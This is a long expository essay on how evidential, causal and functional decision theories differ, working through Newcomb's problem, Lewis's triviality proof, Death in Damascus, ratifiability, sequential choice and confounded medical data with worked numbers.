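Subtracting the second line from the first gives the gap between them:

V(A) − U(A) = Σ [P(K | A) − P(K)] · V(A and K)

The bracket measures how much the news that she does A would change her credence in K. The other factor is what A is worth if K is true. In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time and an agent equally likely to do either act, the gaps are:

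One-boxing: (0.99 − 0.5) × 1,000,000 + (0.01 − 0.5) × 0 = 490,000

Two-boxing: (0.01 − 0.5) × 1,001,000 + (0.99 − 0.5) × 1,000 = −490,000

These match the differences between the evidential and causal totals calculated before.

For any act, the brackets add up to zero, because P(K | A) and P(K) each add up to one. A bonus the agent gets under every hypothesis therefore has no effect on the gap. Two-boxing brings an extra $1,000 whether or not the million is there, so the $1,000 cancels out, leaving a gap of $490,000.

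A gap need not lead to different choices. CDT values two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing, so EDT reverses the ranking only if the gap for one-boxing exceeds the gap for two-boxing by more than $1,000. With a predictor who is right 50.04 percent of the time, the gap is plus $400 for one-boxing and minus $400 for two-boxing. The difference is only $800, so both theories rank two-boxing higher.

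### When the theories agree

If an act is no evidence about K, then P(K | A) equals P(K), every bracket is zero, and the theories give the act the same value. Many everyday decisions are like this. Someone who has read the weather forecast learns nothing more about the weather from her own decision to take an umbrella.

The gap also vanishes if the agent is certain of K, for example because she has looked into the opaque box, since no act can then change her credence in it. It vanishes too if she doesn't care which hypothesis is true, since V(A and K) is then the same for every K and the bracketed terms cancel.

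Certainty about her own act closes only part of the gap between the two theories. If she is sure that she will two-box, learning that she does so doesn't change her probabilities, and both theories value two-boxing at $11,000. But as she approaches that certainty, the gap between their values for one-boxing grows toward $980,000, because learning that she one-boxes would be more and more surprising.

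*Mixed strategy ratifiability implies CDT EDT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a more elaborate set of conditions. It considers agents who choose a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each act. Every act gets at least a small probability, and the agent knows her strategy when she evaluates the acts. If a predictor can foresee her strategy but not the random draw that selects an act from it, the act she draws gives her no further evidence about the forecast, so the brackets are zero. If the predictor could also foresee the draw, the act would again be evidence and the two calculations would again differ.

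### Stalnaker's proposal

The theories would agree in every problem if the probability of "if A, then O" were always the conditional probability of O given A. Ordinary judgement supports something close to this. Someone asked how likely it is that a die landed on six if it landed on an even number will naturally answer one in three, which is P(six | even). Bradley reports that introspection and experiments on hypothetical reasoning strongly support such an equation.

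Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, aimed to connect the meaning of conditional sentences with conditional probability. His suggestion, as Edgington (1986) describes it, was to define the conditional as the proposition that has the required probability:

P(A → C) = P(C | A)

In 1972, Stalnaker proposed to Lewis that expected utility be calculated using the probability of a conditional, P(A □→ O). If this probability always equaled P(O | A), U(A) would always equal V(A), and CDT would be EDT in different notation.

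The counterfactual that CDT uses violates the equation. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's credence that she would get the million if she one-boxed is 0.5, while the conditional probability that she gets it given that she one-boxes is 0.99. If some other conditional obeyed the equation, perhaps the ordinary "if I take one box, I will get the million", both theories would use credences in conditionals and would differ only in which "if" they used. Lewis published a proof against the existence of such a conditional in 1976.

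### The triviality proof

The proof makes three assumptions. First, "A → C" expresses the same proposition whatever a person's credences are. Second, Stalnaker's equation holds for every credence function that a person could have, as long as A has a positive probability. Third, if a person could have certain credences, she could also have the credences that result from conditioning them on C or on not-C. The proof starts with any credences that give a positive probability both to "A and C" and to "A and not-C".

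1. P(A → C) = P(A → C | C) · P(C) + P(A → C | not-C) · P(not-C)
2. P(A → C | C) = P(C | A and C) = 1
3. P(A → C | not-C) = P(C | A and not-C) = 0
4. P(A → C) = 1 · P(C) + 0 · P(not-C) = P(C)
5. P(C | A) = P(C)

Line 1 is a law of probability that splits the proposition A → C into the part where C is true and the part where C is false. Line 2 applies Stalnaker's equation to someone who has just learned C. She is certain of C, so she is also certain of C given A. Line 3 does the same for someone who has learned that C is false. Line 4 substitutes these results into line 1, and line 5 uses the equation again to replace P(A → C) with P(C | A).

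Line 5 implies that nothing is ever evidence for anything else. Learning that the die shows an even number would not change the probability of a six, so one third would equal one sixth. In Newcomb's problem, 0.99 would equal 0.5. The equation can hold only for people whose credences contain no such correlations, which is why philosophers call this a triviality result.

### Ways around the proof

In *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, Lewis (1986) answered two objections to the assumption about conditioning. The milder objection is that a person's total evidence is always fairly specific, so she may never learn only that C is false. Lewis replaced C and not-C with a finite list of mutually exclusive things she might learn, including C. Line 1 then has a term for each item. The term for C is still P(C), and the others are zero because those items rule out C, so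 the conclusion is the same.

The other objection is that a reasonable person never becomes certain of her evidence, so she never conditions at all. Lewis thought that an ideally rational agent would. If she never mistakes her evidence but gives some credence to having done so, someone could profit by selling her insurance against mistakes she never makes. He accepted that ordinary people should be more cautious, and gave another proof for those who merely raise their credence in C. When such a person raises it by equal steps, her credence in any fixed proposition also changes by equal steps, but a conditional probability generally does not. Suppose the Newcomb agent gets a hint and raises her credence in the million from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9. The probability of the million given one-boxing rises from 0.99 to about 0.996 and then 0.999. The second rise is about half the size of the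 first, so this conditional probability cannot equal her credence in any fixed proposition at all three stages.

Lewis conceded that his proofs do not affect someone who denies that "A → C" always expresses the same proposition. On that view, what an "if" sentence means depends on the speaker's credences. The drawback is that a person changes the meaning of her own conditionals whenever she learns something, and two people with different evidence who seem to disagree about a conditional may mean different things by it. *Triviality For Restrictor Conditionals* calls such appeals to context a well-known strategy, but finds them implausible for the account of conditionals it examines.

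The logician Ernest Adams kept the equation. On his approach, the conditional probability gives a conditional's degree of acceptability, but the conditional does not express a proposition that could be true or false, so line 1 does not apply to it. This approach makes conditionals inside longer sentences harder to explain. It also does little to help merge the two theories, because if "the probability of A → O" is only another name for P(O | A), a formula that uses it is EDT's formula.

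A related way to avoid Lewis's triviality results is to give conditionals a third truth value. "If A, then C" is true when A and C are both true, false when A is true and C is false, and undefined when A is false. Its probability is the chance that it is true given that it is defined, which is P(C | A). This idea goes back to Bruno de Finetti. Mura (2021), in *Bypassing Lewis Triviality Results*, develops it into a semantics that also covers compound conditionals, and argues that Lewis's results do not affect it.

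The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a problem that three-valued accounts create for comparing options. The sentence "if I take one box I'll get the million, and if I take both I'll get a thousand" could never be true, because one half is always undefined. One could repair this by ignoring the undefined half of a conjunction, but then adding a trivial truth to a conditional changes its probability. The agent's credence in "if I take one box I'll get the million" would be 0.99, but her credence in "either it is raining or it isn't, and if I take one box I'll get the million" would be 0.995, because the longer sentence would be true whenever she took both boxes.

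Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, objects to the second assumption. He argues that the triviality proofs rest on an implausibly strong view of what makes a constraint on credences a rational requirement, and that Lewis later gave up this view in other contexts. A defender of the equation can then keep it as a norm without requiring it to hold for every credence function in the proof. But the norm would no longer guarantee that U(A) = V(A) in every problem.

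Unless one of these escapes works, EDT and CDT differ in more than the value of one term. Gibbard and Harper's term is a credence in a single proposition, A □→ O, while EDT's is a ratio of two credences, and no single proposition has that ratio as its probability for everyone. CDT may face a similar difficulty. Williams (2012), in *Counterfactual Triviality*, gives an impossibility argument, modelled on Lewis's, against the natural idea that a person's credence in A □→ O should match the chance she expects O to have given A, and against similar principles. If it succeeds, followers of CDT can still use Lewis's dependency hypotheses or imaging, since neither requires the causal probability to be a credence in one counterfactual.

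### A causal theory that collapses into EDT

A theory can mention causes in its formula and still give EDT's results. In 2011, Edgington proposed weighting each outcome by the probability, given the act, that the act causally influences that outcome. She wanted a theory that recommends smoking in the smoking lesion case and also handles certain counterexamples to CDT. Mohajeri (2023) argues in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory* that Edgington's theory fails to recommend smoking and agrees with EDT whenever it assigns a value.

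In his version of the smoking lesion case, the agent's probability of cancer is 0.6 if she smokes and 0.2 if she quits, and cancer shortens her life. A short life is worth 1 with the pleasure of smoking and 0 without it, and a long life is worth 11 with the pleasure and 10 without. Edgington reasoned that smoking never causes a short life in this case, so the probability that it does is zero. With her weights, smoking gets 11 and quitting gets 0.

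Mohajeri replies that the full outcome is "a short life with the pleasure of smoking", and smoking does cause the pleasure. Whenever that outcome happens to a smoker, her smoking has influenced part of it. The weights are therefore 0.6 and 0.4 for smoking, and 0.2 and 0.8 for quitting. Smoking is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5 and quitting is worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, as in EDT. He adds that Edgington's own method depends on which part of the outcome one asks about. If one asks whether smoking causes a long life, the answer is again no, but smoking is then worth 1 instead of 11.

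The general argument is that the weight equals P(C | A). It cannot be higher, because any outcome the act causes also occurs. It cannot be lower if every outcome includes something the act causes and causing part of an outcome counts as influencing the whole. If her act has some effect on the world, the agent can always describe the outcomes in enough detail to include such a part, and adding detail she doesn't care about should not change the act's value.

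The weakest step is inferring influence on the whole from influence on a part. A critic could say that smoking brings about the pleasure but not the combination of pleasure and early death. Mohajeri's second argument does not use this step. The probabilities P(C | A) add up to one, and no weight can exceed the corresponding probability. If any weight were lower, the weights would add up to less than one, and the result would not be an average of the outcomes' utilities. Edgington told him by email that her calculation was "not a proper way of averaging" and that she hoped a proper way existed.

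The collapse comes from the phrase "given the act". Conditioning on smoking raises an agent's credence that she has the gene, and causal language elsewhere in the formula does not undo that. The same happens with counterfactuals. On almost any account of conditionals, if A is true, then A □→ C is true just when C is, so the probability of A □→ C given A is P(C | A). Likewise, in Lewis's formula, U(A) becomes V(A) when P(K | A) replaces P(K).

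### Functional decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein describe various decision theories as different ways of formalising counterfactual reasoning. For cases in which two acts are logically connected, they suggest a way to fill in P(w ‖ A) other than conditioning or causal supposition. In one such case, two identical deterministic agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the probability that the other agent cooperates is p, CDT values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so it recommends defecting. But the agents run the same procedure on the same input, so they cannot choose differently. If an agent evaluates each act by supposing that this procedure outputs it, she values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 1.

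Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented in 2017, generalises this reasoning. The agent supposes that her decision procedure has a certain output and adjusts everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it. In Newcomb's problem, an accurate predictor has modelled the procedure, so the probability of the million is 0.99 if the output is "one-box", and FDT gives the same values as EDT.

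FDT and EDT differ about the smoking lesion, at least on the usual account of EDT. The gene does not depend on what the agent's decision procedure outputs, so FDT gives it the same probability whether the agent smokes or quits. If the agent is equally likely to smoke or quit, her overall probability of cancer is 0.4. With Mohajeri's utilities, the expected utility of smoking is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 11 = 7, and that of quitting is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

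| | One-box | Two-box | Smoke | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | 5 | 8 |
| CDT | $500,000 | $501,000 | 7 | 6 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | 7 | 6 |

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, describe all three theories in one framework. Their graphs have nodes for both the variables and the mechanisms that set them. This lets them distinguish a change to a single act from a change to the rule that produces it.

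The term FDT puts into the formula is less well defined than the other two. A deterministic procedure has only one output for a given input, so supposing a different output means supposing something mathematically false. Probability theory has a formula for conditioning, and causal graphs have one for interventions, but there is no agreed formula for supposing a mathematical falsehood. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that a satisfactory theory of such counterfactuals did not yet exist.

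### Does almost any rule fit?

The general formula has room for a third theory, and with only Fusco's two conditions on supposition, it excludes very little. An optimist could suppose an act by giving all the probability to the best world in which she does it. This meets both conditions, because each supposition is a probability function that gives the supposed act a probability of one. By the formula, Ahmed's bettor should then back Dunaden, the less likely winner, because the prize is larger. A pessimist can use the worst world in the same way, and a suitable rule can give an act any value between the utilities of its worst and best outcomes. So if two theories fit the formula, that is only weak evidence that they are closely related.

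The formula is more informative if the rule of supposition must meet further conditions. Fusco discusses a proof by Adam Elga that shows how much follows from one such condition. An agent is confident in a deterministic theory of physics, D. In one problem, she can bet on D by raising her hand or against D by keeping her hand down, and the prize is the same either way. In a separate Newcomb problem, H is a description of the past which, together with D, implies that she raises her hand. She gets a large prize if H is true, whatever she does, and a small bonus for keeping her hand down. Causal decision theorists generally think she should keep her hand down for the bonus, and Elga thinks she should also bet on D in the first problem.

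Elga assumes that supposing an act never gives any probability to combinations that D rules out, such as D and H both being true while her hand stays down. On the supposition that she raises her hand, H is then at least as probable as D. On the supposition that she keeps it down, H is at most as probable as the falsehood of D. If she should bet on D, D must be more probable on the first supposition than its falsehood is on the second. So H is more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand than on the supposition that she keeps it down. If the large prize is big enough compared with the bonus, she should therefore raise her hand in the Newcomb problem too. No rule of supposition that satisfies the assumption gives both of the verdicts Elga wanted for prizes of every size. Fusco replies on behalf of CDT that the agent need not have the same credences in both problems, because her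 credences can change as she deliberates.

A milder condition excludes the optimist. It requires that supposing an act never lower the probability of any world in which the agent does it. Conditioning satisfies this because it scales those probabilities up, and imaging does because it only adds to them. The optimist violates it by giving every world but the best a probability of zero. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent is equally likely to take one box or both, the condition puts the probability of the million between 0.495 and 0.995 for one-boxing, and between 0.005 and 0.505 for two-boxing. One-boxing is then worth between $495,000 and $995,000, and two-boxing between $6,000 and $506,000. These ranges overlap, so the condition allows either act to have the higher value, and arguing for one theory over the other requires a further claim about what supposing an act should preserve.

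## Looking for differences outside the shared formula

The general formula evaluates an act using an agent's credences at one moment. But credences can change during deliberation, and many acts are the first in a series. If EDT and CDT differ only in their probability term, that term should account for any difference in how they handle changing credences and later choices.

### Death in Damascus

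In a story that Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man the next day. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there, because Death's appointment book already listed Aleppo. Now suppose the man knows that the book's entries are highly reliable predictions made weeks in advance, and that he will die only if he is in the city it lists.

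Suppose the book is right 99 percent of the time about either city, and that survival is worth 100 to him and death 0. If *a* is his credence that he will go to Aleppo, his credence that the book names Aleppo is 0.99*a* + 0.01(1 − *a*), or 0.01 + 0.98*a*. He survives in Damascus if the book names Aleppo, and in Aleppo if it names Damascus, so:

U(Aleppo) = 99 − 98*a*

U(Damascus) = 1 + 98*a*

| Credence in going to Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | V(Aleppo) | V(Damascus) |
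|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 79.4 | 20.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 20.6 | 79.4 | 1 | 1 |

CDT favours Aleppo while he expects to stay in Damascus, and Damascus once he expects to leave for Aleppo. EDT always ranks the cities equally, because he has a one percent chance of surviving in whichever he chooses.

Armendt (2019) notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that a small incentive against travel makes the problem asymmetric. If the ride costs 5, the evidential values are −4 for Aleppo and 1 for Damascus, so EDT recommends staying no matter how confident the agent is that he will leave. CDT's ranking still reverses, but now when his credence that he will leave is about 0.47.

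### Why confidence in an act affects only U(A)

Let A₁, A₂ and so on be all the acts open to an agent. Suppose her credences in these acts shift, but the probability of everything else given each act stays the same. This assumes that she may have credences about her own acts, which some philosophers dispute.

V(A) is the sum of P(w | A) · u(w) over possible worlds. The only probabilities in this sum are conditional on A, so the shift doesn't change V(A) as long as P(A) stays above zero.

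Lewis's formula for U(A) multiplies V(A and K) by P(K) for each dependency hypothesis K. V(A and K) also stays the same, because it depends only on how probability is divided among the worlds in which she does A. But her credence in K depends on what she expects to do:

P(K) = Σ P(Aᵢ) · P(K | Aᵢ)

Substituting this into Lewis's formula and adding up the terms for each act separately gives:

U(A) = Σ P(Aᵢ) · Uᵢ(A), where Uᵢ(A) = Σ P(K | Aᵢ) · V(A and K)

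Uᵢ(A) is the causal value that A would have if the agent became practically certain of doing Aᵢ. U(A) is the average of these values, weighted by her confidence in each act. Going to Aleppo has a causal value of 1 for a man sure to go there and 99 for a man sure to stay, so the weighted average is *a* × 1 + (1 − *a*) × 99, or 99 − 98*a* as before.

When Aᵢ is A, Uᵢ(A) is the same sum as V(A), so an act's evidential value is the causal value it would have for someone certain that they will do it.

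The causal values of acts can change without changing their order. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead whatever the agent expects to do. With two acts, the ranking can reverse only if the better act depends on which one the agent is sure of doing. Death in Damascus meets this condition, because a man who is sure he will be in one city ranks the other higher.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose a benefactor with the same accuracy leaves $120 in Aleppo if she predicts that the man will go there, and $100 in Damascus if she predicts that he will stay. EDT recommends Aleppo, which has an expected value of $118.80, compared with $99 for Damascus. Under CDT, a man who starts out 80 percent confident of staying values Damascus at $79.40 and Aleppo at $24.72, so he has no reason to leave. But CDT recommends Aleppo to a man with the same conditional probabilities who starts out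 confident of leaving.

### Ratifiable and mixed acts

Some theorists add a rule that an agent should choose only a ratifiable act, meaning one that still looks best supposing she has decided on it. Two-boxing is ratifiable on CDT, but in Death in Damascus neither choice of city is. Schwarz says he is not sure what the man should do in that case.

William Harper's solution uses mixed acts, in which a chance device selects the city. If Death can foresee the man's decision to toss a fair coin but not how it lands, the book is equally likely to name either city. Both cities then have the same value, so the man has no reason to abandon the toss. According to *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (published online in 2022), Harper recommends maximising causal expected utility among the ratifiable options, which requires mixed acts to be freely available. But they might not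 be freely available. In a version by Paul Weirich that Armendt describes, Death hunts down anyone who randomises, wherever he is. Armendt also warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it.

A coin that costs something to use also raises a difficulty for CDT. In the blog post *Dicing with death*, the man can pay a small fee to let a coin toss that Death can't predict make his choice. If the fee is worth 1, tossing has a value of 49 on both theories. EDT recommends paying, since going to either city directly is worth only 1. On CDT, the two cities' values always add up to 100, so at least one of them is worth 50 or more and he should not pay. The post replies that this reasoning neglects how his credences change as he deliberates. But no change in his credences can make the toss the best act on CDT, so the reply needs a further rule about when he may stop deliberating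 and act.

### Deliberation until credences settle

Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which an agent grows more confident that she will perform acts that look better than what she currently expects to get. Suppose the man shifts his credence in going to Aleppo toward the better city by 0.008 for each unit of difference between the two causal values. If he starts at 0.2, his credence moves to 0.67, then 0.40, 0.55 and 0.47, and gradually approaches 0.5, where the cities are tied and he has no reason to change it further. If his steps were half as large, he would approach 0.5 without overshooting. If they were 1.5 times the original size, he would swing between the extremes and never settle. The outcome therefore depends on a rule for revising credences as well as on CDT's probability term.

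Causal decision theorists disagree about what this process requires of an agent. Joyce argues that she must use all freely available relevant information, including information about her own deliberation, so she should continue deliberating until her credences settle. Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational person's credences are already settled and that she should break the tie with a mixed act.

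Armendt regards both requirements as "adornments" to CDT. He holds that CDT evaluates acts at every moment using the agent's current credences, so a recommendation to go to Aleppo and a later recommendation to stay can both be correct when she receives them. He distinguishes the principle that the best act has the highest causal expected utility from any principle about when to act. Since deliberating can leave the agent worse off, it may be rational to act before her credences settle. He thinks the three views differ little in practice, because someone who foresees a tie can simply pick.

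### How the added rules disagree

A three-box problem from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* shows that the rules can recommend different acts. An agent takes one of a red, a green and a transparent box, whose contents depend on a demon's forecast of her choice:

| | Forecast: red | Forecast: green | Forecast: transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
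| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

Suppose the demon never errs. EDT recommends the red box, which is worth £120, while green is worth £70 and transparent £100. CDT also favours red, at about £103, if the agent gives the three forecasts equal credence. But if she is sure she will take red, CDT favours green, at £130, and if she is sure she will take green, it favours transparent. Only the transparent box is ratifiable, because all three boxes hold £100 if the demon foresaw that she would take it. The ratifiability rule therefore recommends it when mixed acts are excluded.

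Gradual deliberation from equal credences instead leaves her two-thirds confident that she will take red and one-third confident that she will take green. Red and green are then worth £110 each and the transparent box £100, so she picks red or green. If she can also randomise, taking red with probability two-thirds and green with probability one-third is ratifiable too. At equal credences, this mixture is worth about £102, so Harper's rule prefers it to the transparent box. These rules give different advice even though they all use CDT's probabilities.

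Followers of EDT can adopt such rules too. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* lists Jeffrey's ratification requirement among the attempts to reconcile EDT with CDT, along with a later theory of deliberation by Simon Huttegger. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem has decided to one-box, and the predictor foresaw her decision but not whether she would carry it out. The million is then equally likely whichever act she performs, and two-boxing brings her $1,000 more. One-boxing is therefore not ratifiable, and EDT with Jeffrey's requirement recommends taking both boxes.

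### Egan's objection

Andy Egan used unstable problems to argue that CDT gives bad advice. In his Murder Lesion case, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10, and not shooting 0. She thinks she probably won't shoot, but would hit him if she did. She also knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim.

Suppose her credence that she would hit is 0.8 given that she refrains and 0.2 given that she shoots. If she is 10 percent confident that she will shoot, her overall credence that she would hit is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so shooting has a causal value of 4.8 and an evidential value of −6. On CDT she should therefore shoot, which Egan considers irrational because she should expect a shooter to miss. *Egan and Agents* makes a related objection to CDT, using the case of a man who can press a button that kills all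 psychopaths but believes that only a psychopath would press it. Pressing it would be evidence about what pressing it causes, and on CDT he should disregard this evidence.

Armendt replies that Egan wrongly ties CDT to the agent's initial beliefs. When Mary notices that she is inclined to shoot, she should become less confident of her aim. Once she is more than 50 percent confident of shooting, CDT recommends refraining. Armendt suspects that Egan's intuition comes from following Mary's deliberation for only one step.

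The reply shows that CDT does not commit Mary to its first recommendation. But CDT still permits her to shoot if she acts on her initial beliefs, and if her credences settle, it ranks shooting and refraining equally. Anyone who agrees with Egan that only refraining is rational will find both results too permissive, while EDT recommends refraining at any credence. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon calls the right causalist response to pure decision instability an open problem.

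The Alignment Forum's entry *Death in Damascus* describes another difficulty. The man can buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. If he holds his beliefs fixed while choosing, he may buy the ticket, then consider it nearly worthless once he has chosen a city and sell it back for a cent. The entry notes that looking for a stable decision doesn't help, since there isn't one. Settling on a credence of 0.5 doesn't remove the problem either, because he then values the ticket at $5.50 and still buys it.

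### Series of choices

Everitt and colleagues extend the two theories to an agent who alternates between acting and observing. Her policy specifies what she will do after every possible history of acts and observations. In all their versions, she treats her past acts as evidence about hidden facts, but the versions differ in how she treats acts she has not yet performed.

To predict her next observation, a follower of EDT can condition on her next act alone or on her whole policy. Everitt and colleagues describe the evidence as "what I do next" in one case and "the kind of agent I am" in the other. A follower of CDT can similarly intervene on her next act or on every act in the policy, but they prove that both methods give the same probabilities. If s is a hidden state and e the next observation, then:

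P(e | past, do(policy)) = Σ P(s | past) · P(e | s, past, next act) = P(e | past, do(next act))

Intervening on later acts deletes their factors from the product, so those acts carry no information about the hidden state. The probabilities of later observations sum to one and drop out. The proof relies on a graph in which acts affect only what comes after them and adopting a policy has no effects of its own. Adopting a policy could affect the forecast if a predictor could read the policy after the agent adopted it.

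A simplified version of their toxoplasmosis problem shows how the two evidential versions can give different answers. An agent is 50 percent confident that she has a parasite, which would make her ill tonight, for a loss of 10. A doctor can remove it today for a fee of 6, and infected and healthy people see the doctor equally often. Tomorrow she will meet a kitten, and petting it is worth 1. Infected people pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2.

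By tomorrow the illness will have struck or not, so she will have no reason to avoid petting the kitten. If she sees the doctor, her total is −6 + 1 = −5 on every version. If she doesn't, the values are:

Conditioning on the next act: 0.5 × (−10) + 1 = −4

Conditioning on the whole policy: 0.8 × (−10) + 1 = −7

If she conditions only on her next act, she declines the doctor, because declining is not evidence of infection. If she conditions on her policy, her plan to pet the kitten is evidence that she has the parasite, so she pays the fee. Under CDT, declining is worth −4, and she keeps her money.

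Everitt and colleagues give an example with the opposite result. Seeing the doctor lowers the agent's utility by 4, and she plans not to pet the kitten if she meets one. Going without the doctor is worth about −4.3 if she conditions on her next act and −3.5 if she conditions on her policy, so she sees the doctor only in the first case. But this disagreement depends on a pointless second act that she must also perform after falling ill, which has a probability of one half in their model. Without this act, the policy value would be about −5.1 and she would see the doctor in both cases.

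Everitt and colleagues also require that the agent would still follow her policy when the time came to act. This matters in the version of Newcomb's problem where she may look into the opaque box before choosing. Conditioning on the whole policy gives "look, then one-box" a value of $990,000, the same as one-boxing without looking. But the requirement excludes that plan, because after looking she would take both boxes. Someone who allowed agents to bind themselves to a plan could drop the requirement and keep the same conditional probabilities.

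### What the probability term settles

| Feature | Does it follow from the probability term? |
|---|---|
| An agent's confidence in her acts can change U(A) but not V(A) | Yes |
| CDT's ranking can reverse during deliberation | Yes, if she updates her credences |
| When to stop deliberating and how to break ties | No |
| Whether an act must be ratifiable, and whether mixed acts are available | No, and either theory can add the requirement |
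| EDT has two sequential versions and CDT has one | Yes, given the assumptions about the graph |
| Which evidential version is correct | No |
| Whether a plan must be one the agent will carry out | No |

Joyce's requirement is harder to classify because he bases it on a general duty to use free information. If that duty applies to everyone, it applies to followers of EDT too, but learning only how confident they are of each act would not change their evidential values. In that respect, the same rule would affect CDT but not EDT, and the difference would come from the probability term. If the duty is instead a special addition to CDT, then CDT with and without it are different theories that share a formula. The claim that EDT and CDT differ "only" in how they calculate probabilities is therefore most secure for a single evaluation with fixed credences. For a complete theory of choice, it holds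 only if both theories also include the same rules about when to act and how to plan.

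## Checking whether evidential decision theory ignores relevant information

So far we have assumed that the agent already has her probabilities. In practice she often has to estimate them from records of what other people did and what happened to them, and these records contain correlations that don't reflect what an act causes. Critics argue that EDT cannot set these correlations aside because it doesn't consider causation. If they are right, EDT leaves out information that CDT uses. This objection concerns information the agent already has. Lewis also objected that EDT tells agents to avoid evidence they don't yet have, and Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with him in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*.

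### The dispute over HAART

The LessWrong post *Random variables and Evidential Decision Theory* grew out of an argument about HAART, a combination of drugs that suppresses HIV. In the example, doctors give HAART mostly to the sickest patients, so patients who take it die more often than patients who don't, even though it saves lives. Ilya Shpitser, who works on causal inference, argued that a doctor who applied EDT's formula to these patients' records would withhold the drugs and end up in jail.

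Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill:

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |

The death rate is lower with the drug among severe patients and among mild ones, but higher with the drug overall. This happens because 80 percent of the treated patients were severely ill, compared with 20 percent of the untreated:

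P(death | treated) = 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.33

P(death | untreated) = 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.20

Severity is a confounder, since it influences both who gets the drug and who dies. A statistician can remove its effect by giving both groups the same mix of patients as the hospital as a whole, which is half severe and half mild. Statisticians call this adjusting for severity:

P(death | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225

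P(death | do(withhold)) = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.35

The raw rates favour withholding the drug and the adjusted rates favour giving it. Both are calculated from the same four death rates and differ only in the weight given to severe cases, which is P(severe | act) for the raw rates and P(severe) for the adjusted rates. Similarly, Jeffrey's formula uses probabilities conditional on the act as weights, while Lewis's uses unconditional probabilities.

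Naive EDT, which uses the raw frequencies, also gives strange advice to a doctor who has mislaid a patient's chart. It recommends the drug if she knows the patient is severely ill and if she knows he is mildly ill, but not if she doesn't know which. A commenter on *What’s Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, a post defending EDT, objected to the theory with a similar case. A vaccine protects both a high-risk group and everyone else, but high-risk people seek it out, so vaccinated people are infected more often overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

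### Conditioning on all the evidence

Evidentialists reply that 33 percent is the wrong number to put into EDT's formula. The formula uses the probability that this patient will die if this doctor treats him, given everything she knows. *Random variables and Evidential Decision Theory* responds to Shpitser that the recorded death rates describe other patients' outcomes, which are different variables from this patient's outcome, though they look similar. The rates are evidence about the next patient, but need not equal his probability of dying.

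This reply is clearly correct for a doctor who has read the chart. She knows whether her patient is severely ill, so she compares 40 percent with 60 percent, or 5 percent with 10 percent, and treats him in either case.

The doctor without a chart has to consider where the correlation came from. Earlier doctors prescribed the drug more often to severe patients because they knew which patients were severe. She doesn't know whether her patient is severe, so her prescribing the drug is no evidence that he is. Her credence that he is severe should be 0.5 whether or not she treats him, so his probability of death is 22.5 percent if she treats him and 35 percent if she doesn't. These are the adjusted figures, and she reached them by conditioning. She would get 33 percent only if she regarded her patient as a random member of the treated group.

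A respondent in the vaccine discussion made the same point with different numbers. In his example, about 27 percent of vaccinated people and 15 percent of unvaccinated people get infected. But for a child with the general population's 80 percent chance of being low-risk, the probability of infection is 13.2 percent with the vaccine and 16.8 percent without it.

The mistake in naive EDT resembles selection bias. Rich people throw away more expensive things than poor people do, but someone who already knows how much money she has should not expect to be richer after throwing away her watch. The agent needs a suitable reference class, meaning a group of past cases similar enough to hers to serve as evidence. There is no general rule for choosing one. "Everyone who took the drug" is too broad, and "doctors exactly like me who had lost this chart" is probably empty.

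People usually know by intuition that switching off a fire alarm does not make a fire less likely, but a machine may not. The commenter on *Random variables and Evidential Decision Theory* who gave the fire alarm example applies it to a robot. If the robot conditions on its own acts as if they were observations, it will switch off a ringing alarm to make a fire less likely. A programmer cannot tell the robot to use common sense, but can give it a rule by using do(alarm off).

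*What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* defends EDT more boldly. It describes a farmer who wants rain and knows that rain is more likely when his lawn is wet, and that his sprinklers will wet the lawn. It does not follow that rain is more likely if he turns on the sprinklers. Similarly, a die is more likely to show four if it shows an even number, and two is even, but a die that shows two can't show four. A real farmer knows from experience that sprinklers don't bring rain, so EDT gives him no reason to use them. If he knew nothing except those two correlations, the author thinks, he would be right to turn them on. The author likewise says that if he knew only the frequencies in the vaccine case, he would not have his child vaccinated.

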